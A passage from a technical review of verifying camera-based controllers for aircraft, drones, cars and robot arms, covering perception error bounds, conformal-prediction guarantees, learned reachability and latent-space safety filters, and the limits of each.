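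Li and colleagues include the environment in their search. Their main example is a small aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2,300 metres from the touchdown point. They vary the daylight's brightness and the sun's angle. If the proof fails, the program removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, fits a new contract and tries again. After 12 rounds, the proof succeeded for the remaining lighting conditions.

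The vision system did badly in the excluded conditions, which included dim light and ordinary daylight with the sun at certain angles, when glare hid the runway markings. Eight of ten simulated landings in these conditions broke the safety requirement. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) fits contracts for five levels of fog, and in heavy fog the error is too large for the safety theorem to apply.

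The final landing contract contained only 92.4% of the sampled estimates, although the theorem requires it to contain all of them. Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings in the accepted conditions. On average, about 14 of the roughly one thousand estimates in each landing broke the contract. All 30 aircraft landed safely, probably because a brief error does little harm if the next estimates are good. But the theorem doesn't cover those landings, so the evidence for their safety is the simulations. In a second example, a drone racing through gates, the target was for the contract to contain only 70% of the estimates.

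Engineers can also use this kind of bound while the machine runs, to work back from an estimate to the range of possible true values. If the drone estimates that the wall is 10 metres away, and the estimate may be off by up to 10% of the true distance, the wall is between 9.1 and 11.1 metres away. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) learns such ranges from data. A real quadcopter that used them landed safely on its pad, while the same system failed without them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) bases each command on the riskiest states in the range, so the drone would act as if the wall were 9.1 metres away.

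### What changes when the light changes

Light, rain, a dirty lens or a sticker on a road sign can change the image without changing the machine's position or speed. The state therefore doesn't include these conditions, and a proof covers them only if the image model or the error bound accounts for them.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used a flight simulator to test how starting position, time of day, clouds and rain affect TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system from Boeing. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. It did so in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

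When Fremont and colleagues replayed the failures with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate, every run succeeded, so the steering rule was adequate and the failures came from the images. Two causes were early morning light and the aircraft's own shadow, which appeared in the images on clear afternoons. Performance fluctuated as the shadow moved and became steady when the simulator stopped drawing it. The aircraft also veered off where a second runway crossed the first, about 1,450 metres along. Tyre marks had almost no effect.

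Training on more varied images helped a lot. The best new version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still failed at the crossing.

These results show how much a proof like the one by Katz and colleagues can leave out, though they don't contradict it. That team verified a different network for the same task on 200 metres of runway. The generator's training images contained no crossing, and Katz and colleagues mention other weather and times of day as future work.

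Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, calculated what a change of light does to the whole closed loop. They sorted TaxiNet's images into bright and dark, and counted how often the network gave each answer for each true position. It estimated the heading correctly for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then built a model for each kind of light, in which the network's answer at every step is random with the measured frequencies. The table gives the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline in 40 steps, if it has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead:

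| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3% |
| bright | dark | 32% |
| dark | bright | 37% |
| dark | dark | 55% |
| mixed at random | mixed at random | 31% |

The last row comes from a single model fitted to all the images. Its 31% is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. An engineer who saw only this number would not know that light was the problem.

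The method needs no analysis of the network, so the network's size doesn't matter. But the model draws a new random answer at every step, whereas a shadow that causes an error now will probably still be there a moment later. Real errors may therefore come in long runs, which can push an aircraft off course more easily than scattered ones. Someone also has to think of sorting the images by light, and the same images could contain a similar, unnoticed difference between wet and dry runways.

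### Checking whether the proof still applies

Engineers can test whether a proof applies in a new environment before they deploy the machine there. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first use data from one environment to compute a range for the probability of each perception error. They prove a limit on the risk that holds for every value in these ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely its error probabilities are to lie in the same ranges.

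For example, suppose a proof assumes that a network misjudges between 1% and 4% of images. If the network misjudges 50 of 2,000 images taken at dusk, its true error rate at dusk is almost certainly in this range, and the proof applies. If it misjudges 200, the rate is almost certainly above 4%, and the proof doesn't apply. The machine may still be safe, but showing that would require a new proof. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial example and on the car that has to climb a hill, and it reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones.

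Cheng and colleagues study a network from Audi that takes images of the road and suggests where the car should go next. They verify only its last few layers, assuming that the neurons feeding into them stay within the ranges seen in training. While the car is driving, a monitor checks this assumption and warns the car if a value leaves its range. A small extra network detects from the same neurons whether the road bends to the right, since no formula over pixels can define this.

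In this way, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight ahead, and they suspect a flaw in the network itself. The proof depends on the extra network, which may fail to recognise some bends. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the extra network did little better than chance, apparently because the last layers no longer contained that information.

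The monitor can also miss a dangerous image. The training data came from one section of a German motorway, and a road elsewhere could look quite different yet keep every neuron within its range. The proof would still cover the last layers, since they depend only on those neurons. But if the earlier layers encode a right bend as a straight road, the extra network may detect no bend, and the property then allows the car to drive straight on.

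## What does a guarantee based on samples cover?

A proof about a few state variables covers a machine that steers by camera only if someone can bound how much the machine's behavior differs from the proof's model. An exact bound would have to cover every possible image, which is rarely practical. Many researchers therefore run the machine a limited number of times, measure the difference on each run, and use statistics to bound it for the next run. The conclusion then holds only with some probability, so we need to know what that probability refers to.

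### Conformal prediction

The usual method is *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to compute a bound that a new error from the same distribution will not exceed, with a chosen probability.

Suppose an engineer flies a drone 60 times from random starting points and writes down one number for each flight, the largest error that occurred. If the 61st flight starts at random in the same way, its error is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the ranking. The probability that it is no larger than the r-th smallest of the first 60 is therefore at least r/61. For a probability of 95%, r must be at least 0.95 × 61 = 57.95, so the engineer uses the 58th smallest error, which is the third-largest. In general, for k flights and a permitted failure probability α,

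r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

This argument works for any distribution of errors and any system, however complicated. It requires only that the new flight is generated in the same way as the old ones. With fewer than 19 flights, r is larger than k, so there is no finite bound at 95%.

### Replacing an image controller with small ones

In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) apply this method to controllers that receive a 64 by 64 pixel image and a velocity. They first train a small network to imitate the image controller using only the state variables, a step called *distillation*. The small network has two layers of 20 neurons. Its commands should match the image controller's, but they should also change slowly as the state changes, because slow change keeps the computed reachable sets tight. When these aims conflict, the training gives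 priority to the match.

POLAR, the Taylor-model tool, then computes the small controller's reachable sets. To extend the result to the image controller, Geng and colleagues run both controllers from the same 60 random starts and measure how much they differ.

The trajectory method records the largest distance between the two systems' states at the same moment in each run. It takes the third-largest of the 60 results as its bound and enlarges every reachable set by that amount. Suppose a pendulum must end at an angle between 0 and 0.35 radians, and the small controller provably brings it to between 0.10 and 0.30. With a bound of 0.03, the enlarged range is 0.07 to 0.33 and the start passes. With a bound of 0.06, the range extends to 0.36 and the start fails.

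The action method uses the largest recorded difference between the two controllers' commands to set a bound. POLAR then recomputes the reachable sets, letting the command vary by that bound at every step. This extra uncertainty builds up over the run, so the sets can become much larger.

One small controller often can't imitate the image controller everywhere. If the bound for some region of starting states is too large, the program divides the region and trains another small controller for each part.

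The tests used the same standard problems as the work on deterministic world models: the pendulum, the weak car on a hill (the "mountain car") and the pole on a cart. A start counts as safe if the system is in a target set after 20 to 60 steps. To estimate which cells were safe, Geng and colleagues divided the starting states into small cells, simulated ten random starts in each, and called a cell truly safe if all ten runs ended in the target set. The table shows how many of these cells each method verified. "Sampling alone" means conformal prediction applied directly to the image controller's runs. "Precision" is the share of the trajectory method's verified cells that were truly safe.

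| Problem | State variables | Sampling alone | Trajectory method | Action method | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 66% | 79% | 41% | 99.9% |
| Mountain car | 2 | 47% | 72% | 27% | 97.9% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 67% | 75% | 72% | 100% |

The trajectory method did best on all three problems, so it helps to use the known dynamics instead of relying on samples for everything. These results use four small controllers, or ten for the mountain car. With only one controller, the trajectory method verified 47% of the pendulum's safe cells and the action method verified 6%.

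The method assumes that each state produces exactly one image. To test how much this matters, Geng and colleagues added random noise to the state before generating the image. At the higher of two noise levels, the trajectory method verified only 53% of the safe starting cells for the pendulum, 42% for the mountain car and 63% for the pole. Its precision stayed above 97%, so the noise mainly caused the method to reject more safe starting cells.

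### One random start or every start

An *average-case* guarantee limits the probability of failure for a start drawn at random from a fixed distribution. An *every-case* guarantee covers each start in a region, however unlikely. The conformal bound gives only an average-case guarantee, but *Bridging Dimensions* states in its main theorem that, with probability at least 95%, the enlarged sets contain every trajectory that the image controller can produce from the region.

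Suppose that for 3% of the starts in a region, the image controller behaves very differently from its small copy. A random start avoids these with 97% probability, so the conformal guarantee holds. But the bound is computed without the two largest of the 60 errors, and there is a 73% chance that the sample includes no more than two of the bad starts. In that case, the enlarged sets can leave out every trajectory from the bad starts. The statement about all trajectories may therefore fail with a probability of 73%, instead of at most 5%. The paper's proof extends the guarantee from one random trajectory to all of them without an argument ruling out this failure.

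The mountain car results show the same gap. In about 2% of the cells that the trajectory method verified, at least one simulated run missed the target. These misses are compatible with a 95% guarantee for a random start, but a single miss disproves a claim about every start in its cell.

A guarantee that covers every case needs more information than samples provide, such as a proven limit on how much a trajectory can change when its starting state changes slightly. With that limit, closely spaced runs could cover the starting states between them. For an image controller, the limit would also have to cover how the image changes, which is the problem that sampling was meant to avoid. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification, and suggest that an exact comparison of the two networks might restore it.

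The 95% is also an average over the whole region, including starts that the program never declares safe. If the program declares only a fifth of the region safe, the 5% of starts that break the bound could all lie in that fifth, and one in four of the starts declared safe could be unsafe. The paper describes 95% as the minimum precision. The measured precision was higher, but the conformal bound doesn't guarantee that minimum.

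### Combining many regions

Geng and colleagues calculate a separate bound for each of 64 regions of starting states for the pendulum, 72 for the mountain car and 625 for the pole. A single random start is still covered with an overall probability of at least 95%, because it lies in one region and each region's bound covers a random start in that region with at least that probability.

A 95% guarantee for each region is weaker than a 95% guarantee for all regions at once. Suppose we make one new run from each of the pendulum's 64 regions, and each run has an independent 95% chance of respecting its bound. The probability that all of them do is 0.95⁶⁴, or less than 4%. For 625 regions it is practically zero. The theorem for several regions nevertheless uses the 95% figure for all of them together.

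The standard remedy is to divide the permitted failure probability among the regions. Each of 64 regions would get 0.05/64, or about 0.08%, and would need at least 1,279 runs instead of 60 to give any finite bound. With 625 regions, each would need 12,499 runs, for a total of 7.8 million. Even then, the guarantee would cover only one random run from each region, not every possible run.

### DeepReach

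Samples can also support a safety calculation when the state has too many variables for a grid. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) train a neural network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value function. They apply it to a nine-variable problem in which three cars must avoid one another, and to a ten-variable problem with a narrow passage.

Here V(x, t) is the smallest safety margin l that the system will have between time t and the horizon T, given the best commands and the worst disturbances. A state is safe if V is positive. For an avoidance problem, the value function satisfies

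min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, t), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

H is the rate at which the system's motion changes V, again with the best command and the worst disturbance. Training doesn't require known solutions. The program picks random states and times, calculates the left side of the equation from the network's output and its slopes, and adjusts the network to bring the result closer to zero. The network first learns the values at time T, where V equals l, and training then gradually includes earlier times.

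Each neuron outputs the sine of a weighted sum of its inputs. A ReLU network would be a poor choice because its slope is constant within each linear region, and both the equation and the safety controller that comes with the solution depend on the slopes of V. The controller always picks the command that increases V fastest.

The computing resources this method needs depend mainly on how complicated V is, and only indirectly on the number of variables. But the network can be wrong between the points used in training, and may give a positive value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable.

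### Correcting the network with simulations

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, test the learned solution by simulation. They sample random states that the network marks as safe and run the learned safety controller from each one. If any run crashes, they find the network's highest value among the starting states that led to a crash, and then accept only states with values above it. They repeat this with new samples until a whole batch contains no crash, which usually takes three or four rounds.

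The batch size is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

where ε is the largest unsafe share of the accepted set that they will tolerate, and β is the probability that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee wrong. They chose ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which gives N = 75,683. This is more than enough. If over 0.1% of a set were unsafe, the chance of drawing 75,683 starts from it without hitting an unsafe one would be less than 1 in 10³².

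For the three cars, the correction removed 26% of the states that the network had marked as safe. Lin and Bansal then simulated a million new starts from the remaining set, and five led to a crash. The failure rate was the same for a rocket-landing problem with six variables, where failure meant missing the landing zone. Both sets still contain unsafe starts, but far fewer than the permitted 0.1%.

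This method has to discard a large part of the set if even one start with a high value crashes. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some crashes and adjust the guarantee to match. If k of N random starts crash, then with probability at least 1 − β, the unsafe share of the set is no more than the ε that solves

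Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, summing over i from 0 to k.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i starts from N. The left side is the probability of seeing k crashes or fewer if the unsafe share is ε. In one test with three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 starts crashed, so we can say with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. In another comparison, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% made the accepted set about 45% larger.

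Lin and Bansal also retrain the network on the simulated outcomes. For a rocket that must avoid no-go zones as it lands, the original network yielded no set that was 99.99% safe, but the retrained one did.

They prove that this way of counting crashes gives the same guarantee as conformal prediction, so their formula also shows how much the 60-run bound in *Bridging Dimensions* depends on luck. Ignoring the two largest of 60 errors is like allowing two crashes in 60 runs. The promised 95% is an average over all the samples the researchers might have drawn. For any one sample, there is a 42% chance that the bound covers less than 95% of new runs, and a 5% chance that it covers less than 90%. Among 64 regions, we should therefore expect about three whose bounds cover less than 90% of runs.

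The guarantee has two limits that matter in practice. DeepReach can account for the worst possible wind, but the simulations don't, and both papers by Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. The guarantee also concerns states drawn at random from the whole set, whereas a safety filter typically lets another controller drive until the machine reaches the edge of the set. The states in which the safety controller takes over could all lie in a thin layer that makes up less than 0.1% of the volume, and in principle every one of them could be unsafe without violating the guarantee.

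### Random starts but every image

Engineers can often collect realistic starting states, but it is much harder to collect a fair sample of all the light and weather a camera will encounter. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* therefore treats the starting states as random but lets an image generator's latent variables take their worst values at every step. The result so covers a shadow that spoils the images throughout a run, as long as the generator can produce that shadow.

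For each of N random starts, a verifier bounds the states that the system could reach within a fixed number of steps. If m of the starts pass, then with probability at least 1 − β, a new random start is safe with a probability of at least

m/N − √(ln(2/β) / (2N)).

The researchers used 2,000 starts and β = 0.05, which makes the square root about 0.03. The formula therefore guarantees only 97% even if every start passes. This is quite pessimistic, since Lin and Bansal's formula gives 99.85% for 2,000 starts with no failures.

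The method was applied to simulated aircraft taxiing, simulated driving, a simulated drone and a physical model car in a miniature city. Training the controllers to be easier to verify raised the guaranteed probabilities well above those of earlier training methods. The images were only 8 by 16 pixels for the ground vehicles and 64 by 64 for the drone.

The guarantee for the real machine also assumes that every real image is within a small distance of some image the generator can produce. To check this, the researchers searched for the closest generated image to each image in a test set. The average error fell quickly as they added latent variables. But an average over test images can't establish that the assumption holds for the worst image in any environment. For the model car, the researchers adapted the generator using just 400 images, which may include little of the variation found in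 outdoor camera images.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of the network that reads the images, without modeling the images themselves. A perception contract also bounds this error, but this paper uses conformal prediction to get a bound that holds with a given probability.

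Their example is also a mountain car, but the network only estimates the car's position, and a separate small network chooses the command. They blur the images, which makes the errors much larger at some positions than at others. A single bound for the whole track would have to allow for the worst positions everywhere. They therefore divide the track into regions and calculate a bound for each region from the network's largest error there in each run.

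One run passes through several regions and could break the bound in any of them, so Waite and colleagues divide the permitted 5% among the regions. With seven regions, each gets about 0.7%. If 1,500 runs pass through a region, its bound is then the tenth-largest error, whereas a single region with the full 5% could use the 75th-largest. Using more regions fits the errors better, but each bound must then cover a larger share of the runs.

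With seven regions, the widest reachable set over 90 steps measured 0.115, about half the 0.225 measured for an earlier method whose bounds vary with time instead of position. The samples support the theorem's claim, which is only that one random run stays inside the computed sets with 95% probability.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, tried giving some regions a larger share of the 5% than others, but this helped only slightly. With seven regions and equal shares, the errors stayed within the bounds for the entire run in 95.2% of 2,000 new runs. The verification took 256 hours, compared with about 48 for the time-based bounds, because the program has to follow separate branches when a reachable set overlaps several regions.

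The position network's training images weren't blurred, but the images in the runs used to calculate the bounds were, so the guarantee covers that kind of blur. It doesn't cover a new controller, which might take the car to other positions or speeds. Waite and colleagues leave that case, and the move from simulation to a real machine, to future work.

### When an average-case guarantee is enough

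An average-case guarantee is useful if a machine makes many ordinary runs, its owner can tolerate some failures, and conditions stay the same. Suppose a warehouse robot stops and calls for help whenever it leaves its predicted path. If it makes 200 trips a day and the prediction covers 95% of them, it will need help about ten times a day, and the owner can plan for that.

If a failure could kill someone, the permitted failure rate has to be much lower, and verifying it takes correspondingly more samples. Lin and Bansal's formula requires about three million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails.

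Random runs, however many, don't protect against an adversary who can choose the start. In the three-car problem, about five starts in a million led to a crash. Someone who controlled the cars' initial positions could search for one of these starts and use it every time. The search may not be difficult. For the ACAS Xu networks, the backward search described earlier found a kind of collision that millions of random encounters had missed. A proof that covers every case still holds against such an adversary, as long as the start and everything else the adversary controls stay within the proof's assumptions.

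Conditions can also change without an adversary. If no starting state becomes more than 20 times as likely as it was during sampling, the probability of failure can grow at most twentyfold, for example from 0.1% to 2%. But if it snows for the first time, the machine faces situations that had no chance of appearing in the sample, and the old runs provide no bound. Engineers have to notice that the old bound no longer applies, but then 60 new runs in the snow are enough for another 95% bound.

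## Can the safety-relevant variables be learned from data?

The methods described so far rely on an engineer to choose the variables that a proof or filter tracks. This is much harder for a robot carrying a bowl of soup, because whether the soup spills depends on how the liquid moves, which no short list of positions and speeds describes. Crowded rooms and the cables mentioned earlier are difficult for the same reason. But a person can usually tell from a picture whether soup has spilled, so researchers try to learn suitable variables from recordings.

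An *encoder* is a network that compresses an observation, or a long list of state variables, into a shorter list of numbers called the *latent state* or code. The image generators described earlier do the reverse, mapping states to images. In an *autoencoder*, a second network is trained to reconstruct the original input from the code, which penalizes the encoder for discarding too much. A *world model* combines an encoder with latent dynamics, which predict the next code from the current code and the action. Engineers can then verify or filter a controller using only the codes.

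### What a latent proof needs

A proof about codes covers the real machine only under three conditions. No unsafe state may share a code with a state the proof treats as safe. The latent dynamics must match the real dynamics to within a known error, and we must be able to convert that error into a safety margin for the real machine.

The first condition is easy to overlook because it holds automatically when an engineer picks variables that include the ones in the property. A learned code is not guaranteed to meet it. Suppose two pans of oil look identical to a camera, but one is at 120°C and the other at 250°C, and the encoder gives both the same code. A filter that reads only the code must either allow more heating for both pans, in which case the hot oil may catch fire, or forbid it for both, in which case the robot can never cook with the cooler pan.

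Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show that a perfect latent model doesn't help. In a simplified version of their example, the state has two variables,

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = x₂,

and the system is safe while h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ is at least zero. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂. Suppose x₁ starts at zero and the controller outputs u = 0. If x₂ also starts at zero, h stays at 1 forever. If x₂ starts at 0.1, it grows as 0.1eᵗ, and the system becomes unsafe after about three seconds.

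The code is zero throughout in both cases. The latent model dz/dt = u predicts it exactly, and the latent barrier function 1 − z satisfies the barrier condition. No monitor that receives only codes and commands can distinguish the two cases, even if it stores their whole history. The code is self-contained in the sense defined earlier, but it omits information that safety depends on.

The same thing happens with a pole balanced on a cart if the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same pole motion. The first cart started at rest in the centre of the track, and the second started 1.5 metres off centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The encoder produced identical codes for both runs, but the first cart crossed one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second crossed the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

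### When a lost variable does limited harm

A dropped variable is less dangerous if it can't grow without limit. Suppose x₂ instead follows dx₂/dt = x₁ − ax₂, with x₁ fixed at 0.5 and x₂ starting between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent barrier stays at 0.5 for any a. With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, so the true h is at least 0.1. With a = 0.4, x₂ can approach 1.25 and h can fall to about −0.12.

Mootz and colleagues call the possible drop in h among states with the same code the *fiber defect*, D. It is measured from a reference state for each code, whose true safety the latent barrier must not overstate. They prove that if the system starts in the set the barrier protects, then

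h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

Here γ is the largest error of the latent dynamics, L is the steepest slope of the latent barrier, and α is the rate in the barrier condition. The filter can compensate for both terms by keeping the barrier far enough above zero, provided it can still satisfy the barrier condition there.

For linear systems, engineers can check in advance whether D is finite. Under some technical conditions, it is finite if safety doesn't depend on any variable that both grows on its own and never affects the code. Otherwise, no continuous latent barrier can certify safety. If a hidden variable affects the code only slightly, a program may be able to recover it from how the code changes, but the estimate will be very sensitive to noise.

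The first term comes from Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. They avoid the second term by excluding from the latent safe set every code that any unsafe state maps to. This is sound, but if every code has at least one unsafe state mapped to it, the latent safe set is empty and there is nothing to certify.

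Their safety example reduces two vehicles with six state variables to three numbers that describe the vehicles' relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. The vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart. An unmodelled disturbance can change their relative position by up to 1 unit per second. With α = 2, this requires a margin of half a unit, so the filter enforces a distance of 5. In a simulation with the worst disturbance, the controlled vehicle reached its goal and kept the required distance. But the example doesn't test whether training would preserve the right information, because they chose the encoder by hand and the distance can be computed directly from the three numbers.

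Lutkus and colleagues learned an encoder that reduces the state of a pole on a cart from four variables to two, and studied stability with a Lyapunov function V of the two latent variables. Under the paper's theorem, a system that starts with V below 6.71 would settle to a value of at most 3.13. Simulated systems did better and settled at the target. The researchers estimated the theorem's constants from grids and simulated runs, and they acknowledge that this is not a rigorous verification. A small V also doesn't always mean that the cart is near its target, because the encoder gives many four-variable states the same code as the target.

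### Training the code to keep what matters

Mootz and colleagues also trained 60 encoders to compress the four variables describing a cart and pole into two. Half learned only to predict the latent dynamics and imitate an expert controller. Training also penalized the other half when a linear formula couldn't recover the cart's position from the two compressed variables.

All but one of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track. For the 29 successful ordinary encoders, the estimated margins used up the barrier's whole range, so the theorem could not certify any region. For 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra penalty, a usable region remained. The median estimated fiber defect was 0.80 for the ordinary encoders and 0.03 for those with the penalty.

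The error of the latent dynamics would have been a poor guide to which encoders were better, because it was slightly larger on average for the encoders trained to retain position. These estimates come from samples, so they can show that an encoder is unsuitable but can't certify a good one. The encoders also received the true state, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

### A finite model that contains the true behaviour

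*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) goes further towards a full proof. It allows a code to have more than one possible successor. Suppose the state is (x, y), the next state is (x + y, 0.1x − y), and the code is z = x + y. The next code is then 1.1x. The states (1, 1) and (2, 0) both have the code 2, but their next codes are 1.1 and 2.2. The method therefore computes a set of possible next codes that contains both.

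Their encoder is a convex function with further restrictions on its layers. These ensure that all states with the same code form one connected region, and so do their next codes if the real dynamics are continuous. The method then has four steps:

1. A program samples up to 500,000 points from each unsafe region and encodes them. It draws the smallest convex shape around the codes and enlarges it enough to contain the whole encoded region with high confidence. For the goal it does the reverse, keeping only codes that no state outside the goal shares.
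2. *Gaussian process regression*, a statistical method based on similarity to known samples, learns the latent dynamics. An extra variable c accounts for the information missing from the code. Letting c take all its possible values gives the set of possible next codes, which the program enlarges by a bound on the regression error.
3. As in the cell method, the program divides the latent space into cells and records which cells can follow which.
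4. A model checker finds the cells from which every path reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell.

If a cell passes, every real state in it reaches the goal safely, with a confidence of at least 99.99%. The latent space had two dimensions in each test:

| System | Original variables | Share of latent space proved | Time to build the finite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying rotation | 3 | over 99.9% | 8 min |
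| The same, with redundant variables | 6 | 100% | 30 min |
| The same, with an obstacle | 6 | 47% | 70 min |
| Robot with range sensors | 26 | 48% | 104 min |

For comparison, Reed and colleagues built a coarse finite model of the six-variable system without using an encoder. After 51 minutes, the only states they had proved would reach the goal were those already there.

Reducing the robot's 26 variables is easier than the number suggests. The robot moves in a plane among fixed obstacles, so its two position coordinates determine all 24 range readings. The learned latent space looked like a flipped and scaled map of the room. The encoder had largely recovered the robot's position, which an engineer could have chosen by hand.

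The proof also relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm. The regression bound requires a limit on how complicated the latent dynamics can be. Reed and colleagues use a method suited to very smooth functions and assume that some such function is extremely close to the true dynamics. That closeness doesn't limit the function's complexity, because smooth functions must become more complicated to approximate a sharp corner more closely. The 99.99% figure accounts for unlucky sampling of the regions, but not for a wrong assumption about smoothness. Their approach also needs recordings of the full state and doesn't yet handle noise.

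### Latent safety filters

Robotics researchers have mostly taken a less formal approach. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the *latent safety filter*, which carries out Hamilton-Jacobi reachability inside a world model. Engineers record camera images and actions, label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier l(z) that is negative for failures. A second network learns the value function

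V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the code that the world model predicts after action a. As before, a positive V means that failure is avoidable, but now only according to the world model. The filter predicts the result of each proposed action and switches to a learned safety controller if V would fall too low.

The method can handle requirements such as not spilling a container, because people only have to label examples. Nakamura and colleagues also tested it on a Dubins car avoiding an obstacle, where they could compare its answer with the correct one computed on a grid. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the requirement after training by supplying an image of a situation to avoid. The filter then treats any code similar enough to that image's code as a failure.

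An error in the world model can make V too high. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained filters on 1,500 recordings of a simulated Dubins car, then added a slippery area where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast. The car hit an obstacle with the original filter and with two later versions designed to detect problems, UNISafe and ACoFi. UNISafe becomes cautious when several predictors disagree, but here they all made the same wrong prediction. ACoFi checks whether successive values of V are consistent, which they can be even when the model is wrong.

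Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted code with the code of the next camera image. Recent errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V it can find within that radius. When the car entered the slippery area, the errors rose, and the filter steered away in time.

They then tested the filters on a real Franka Panda arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The world model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed throws. The tests replayed recorded motions, with 20 successful and 20 failed recordings for each of three conditions, or 480 runs across four filters:

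- Under familiar conditions, every filter prevented a substantial number of failures.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many.
- When the images arrived two thirds of a second late, the best of the older filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one.

Replays can't show whether a filter leaves a robot stuck, because the recorded motion doesn't respond to the filter. In a simulated task where the arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under changed conditions but often stalled. The new filter had more failures than UNISafe but completed the task more often.

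Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem limits only how often the model's error exceeds the radius. With the settings used on the real arm, there is a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 56% of the steps of a ten-second run. The good results on the arm are therefore experimental evidence and don't follow from the theorem. The error check also compares only codes, so it can't detect a hazard that doesn't affect them.

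### Hazards the sensors do not reveal

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies such hazards in cooking. An *estimation gap* occurs when the current observation doesn't reveal a quantity that safety depends on, such as the temperature of a pan seen by an ordinary camera. A *prediction gap* occurs when a failure is visible once it happens but the robot can't reliably anticipate it from its observations.

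They measure the first gap with the *mutual information* between the code and safety, which is how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about whether the state is safe. If half of all pans that look the same are too hot, the camera image gives no information about which ones. They measure the second gap by running the world model forward and checking how well it predicts later failures.

Kim and colleagues also trained world models on thermal or tactile data as well as camera images. On a real Franka Research 3 arm, their remedies made challenging cooking tasks safer but also made the robot more cautious. These measures help diagnose a bad code, but as Mootz and colleagues point out, they don't account for whether the missing quantity decays or keeps growing.

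### Visible hazards that the encoder drops

An encoder can also discard a hazard that is plainly visible. A follow-up study, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a randomly placed block that was visible in the camera images. It compared filters, each using the code of an ordinary world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, or a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

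They set each filter's threshold by conformal prediction to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. To measure how much each code mixes safe and unsafe cases, they grouped similar codes and actions into cells:

| | Ordinary code | Jointly trained code | Separate safety code |
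|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions in a cell with an unsafe one | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Unsafe actions involving the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The separate encoder prevented most of the collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. The other filters had fewer collisions, partly because they often stopped the ball altogether.

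The ordinary code retained no information about the block, yet its filter still met the 2% limit. Most unsafe actions involved the walls, and the filter caught enough of those to offset accepting 15% of the ones involving the block. An average-case guarantee can thus hide a hazard that the filter can't detect. The limit also applies only to single unsafe actions drawn the same way as the random calibration actions, not to whole runs in which a planner chooses the actions.

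### Why the two approaches are hard to combine

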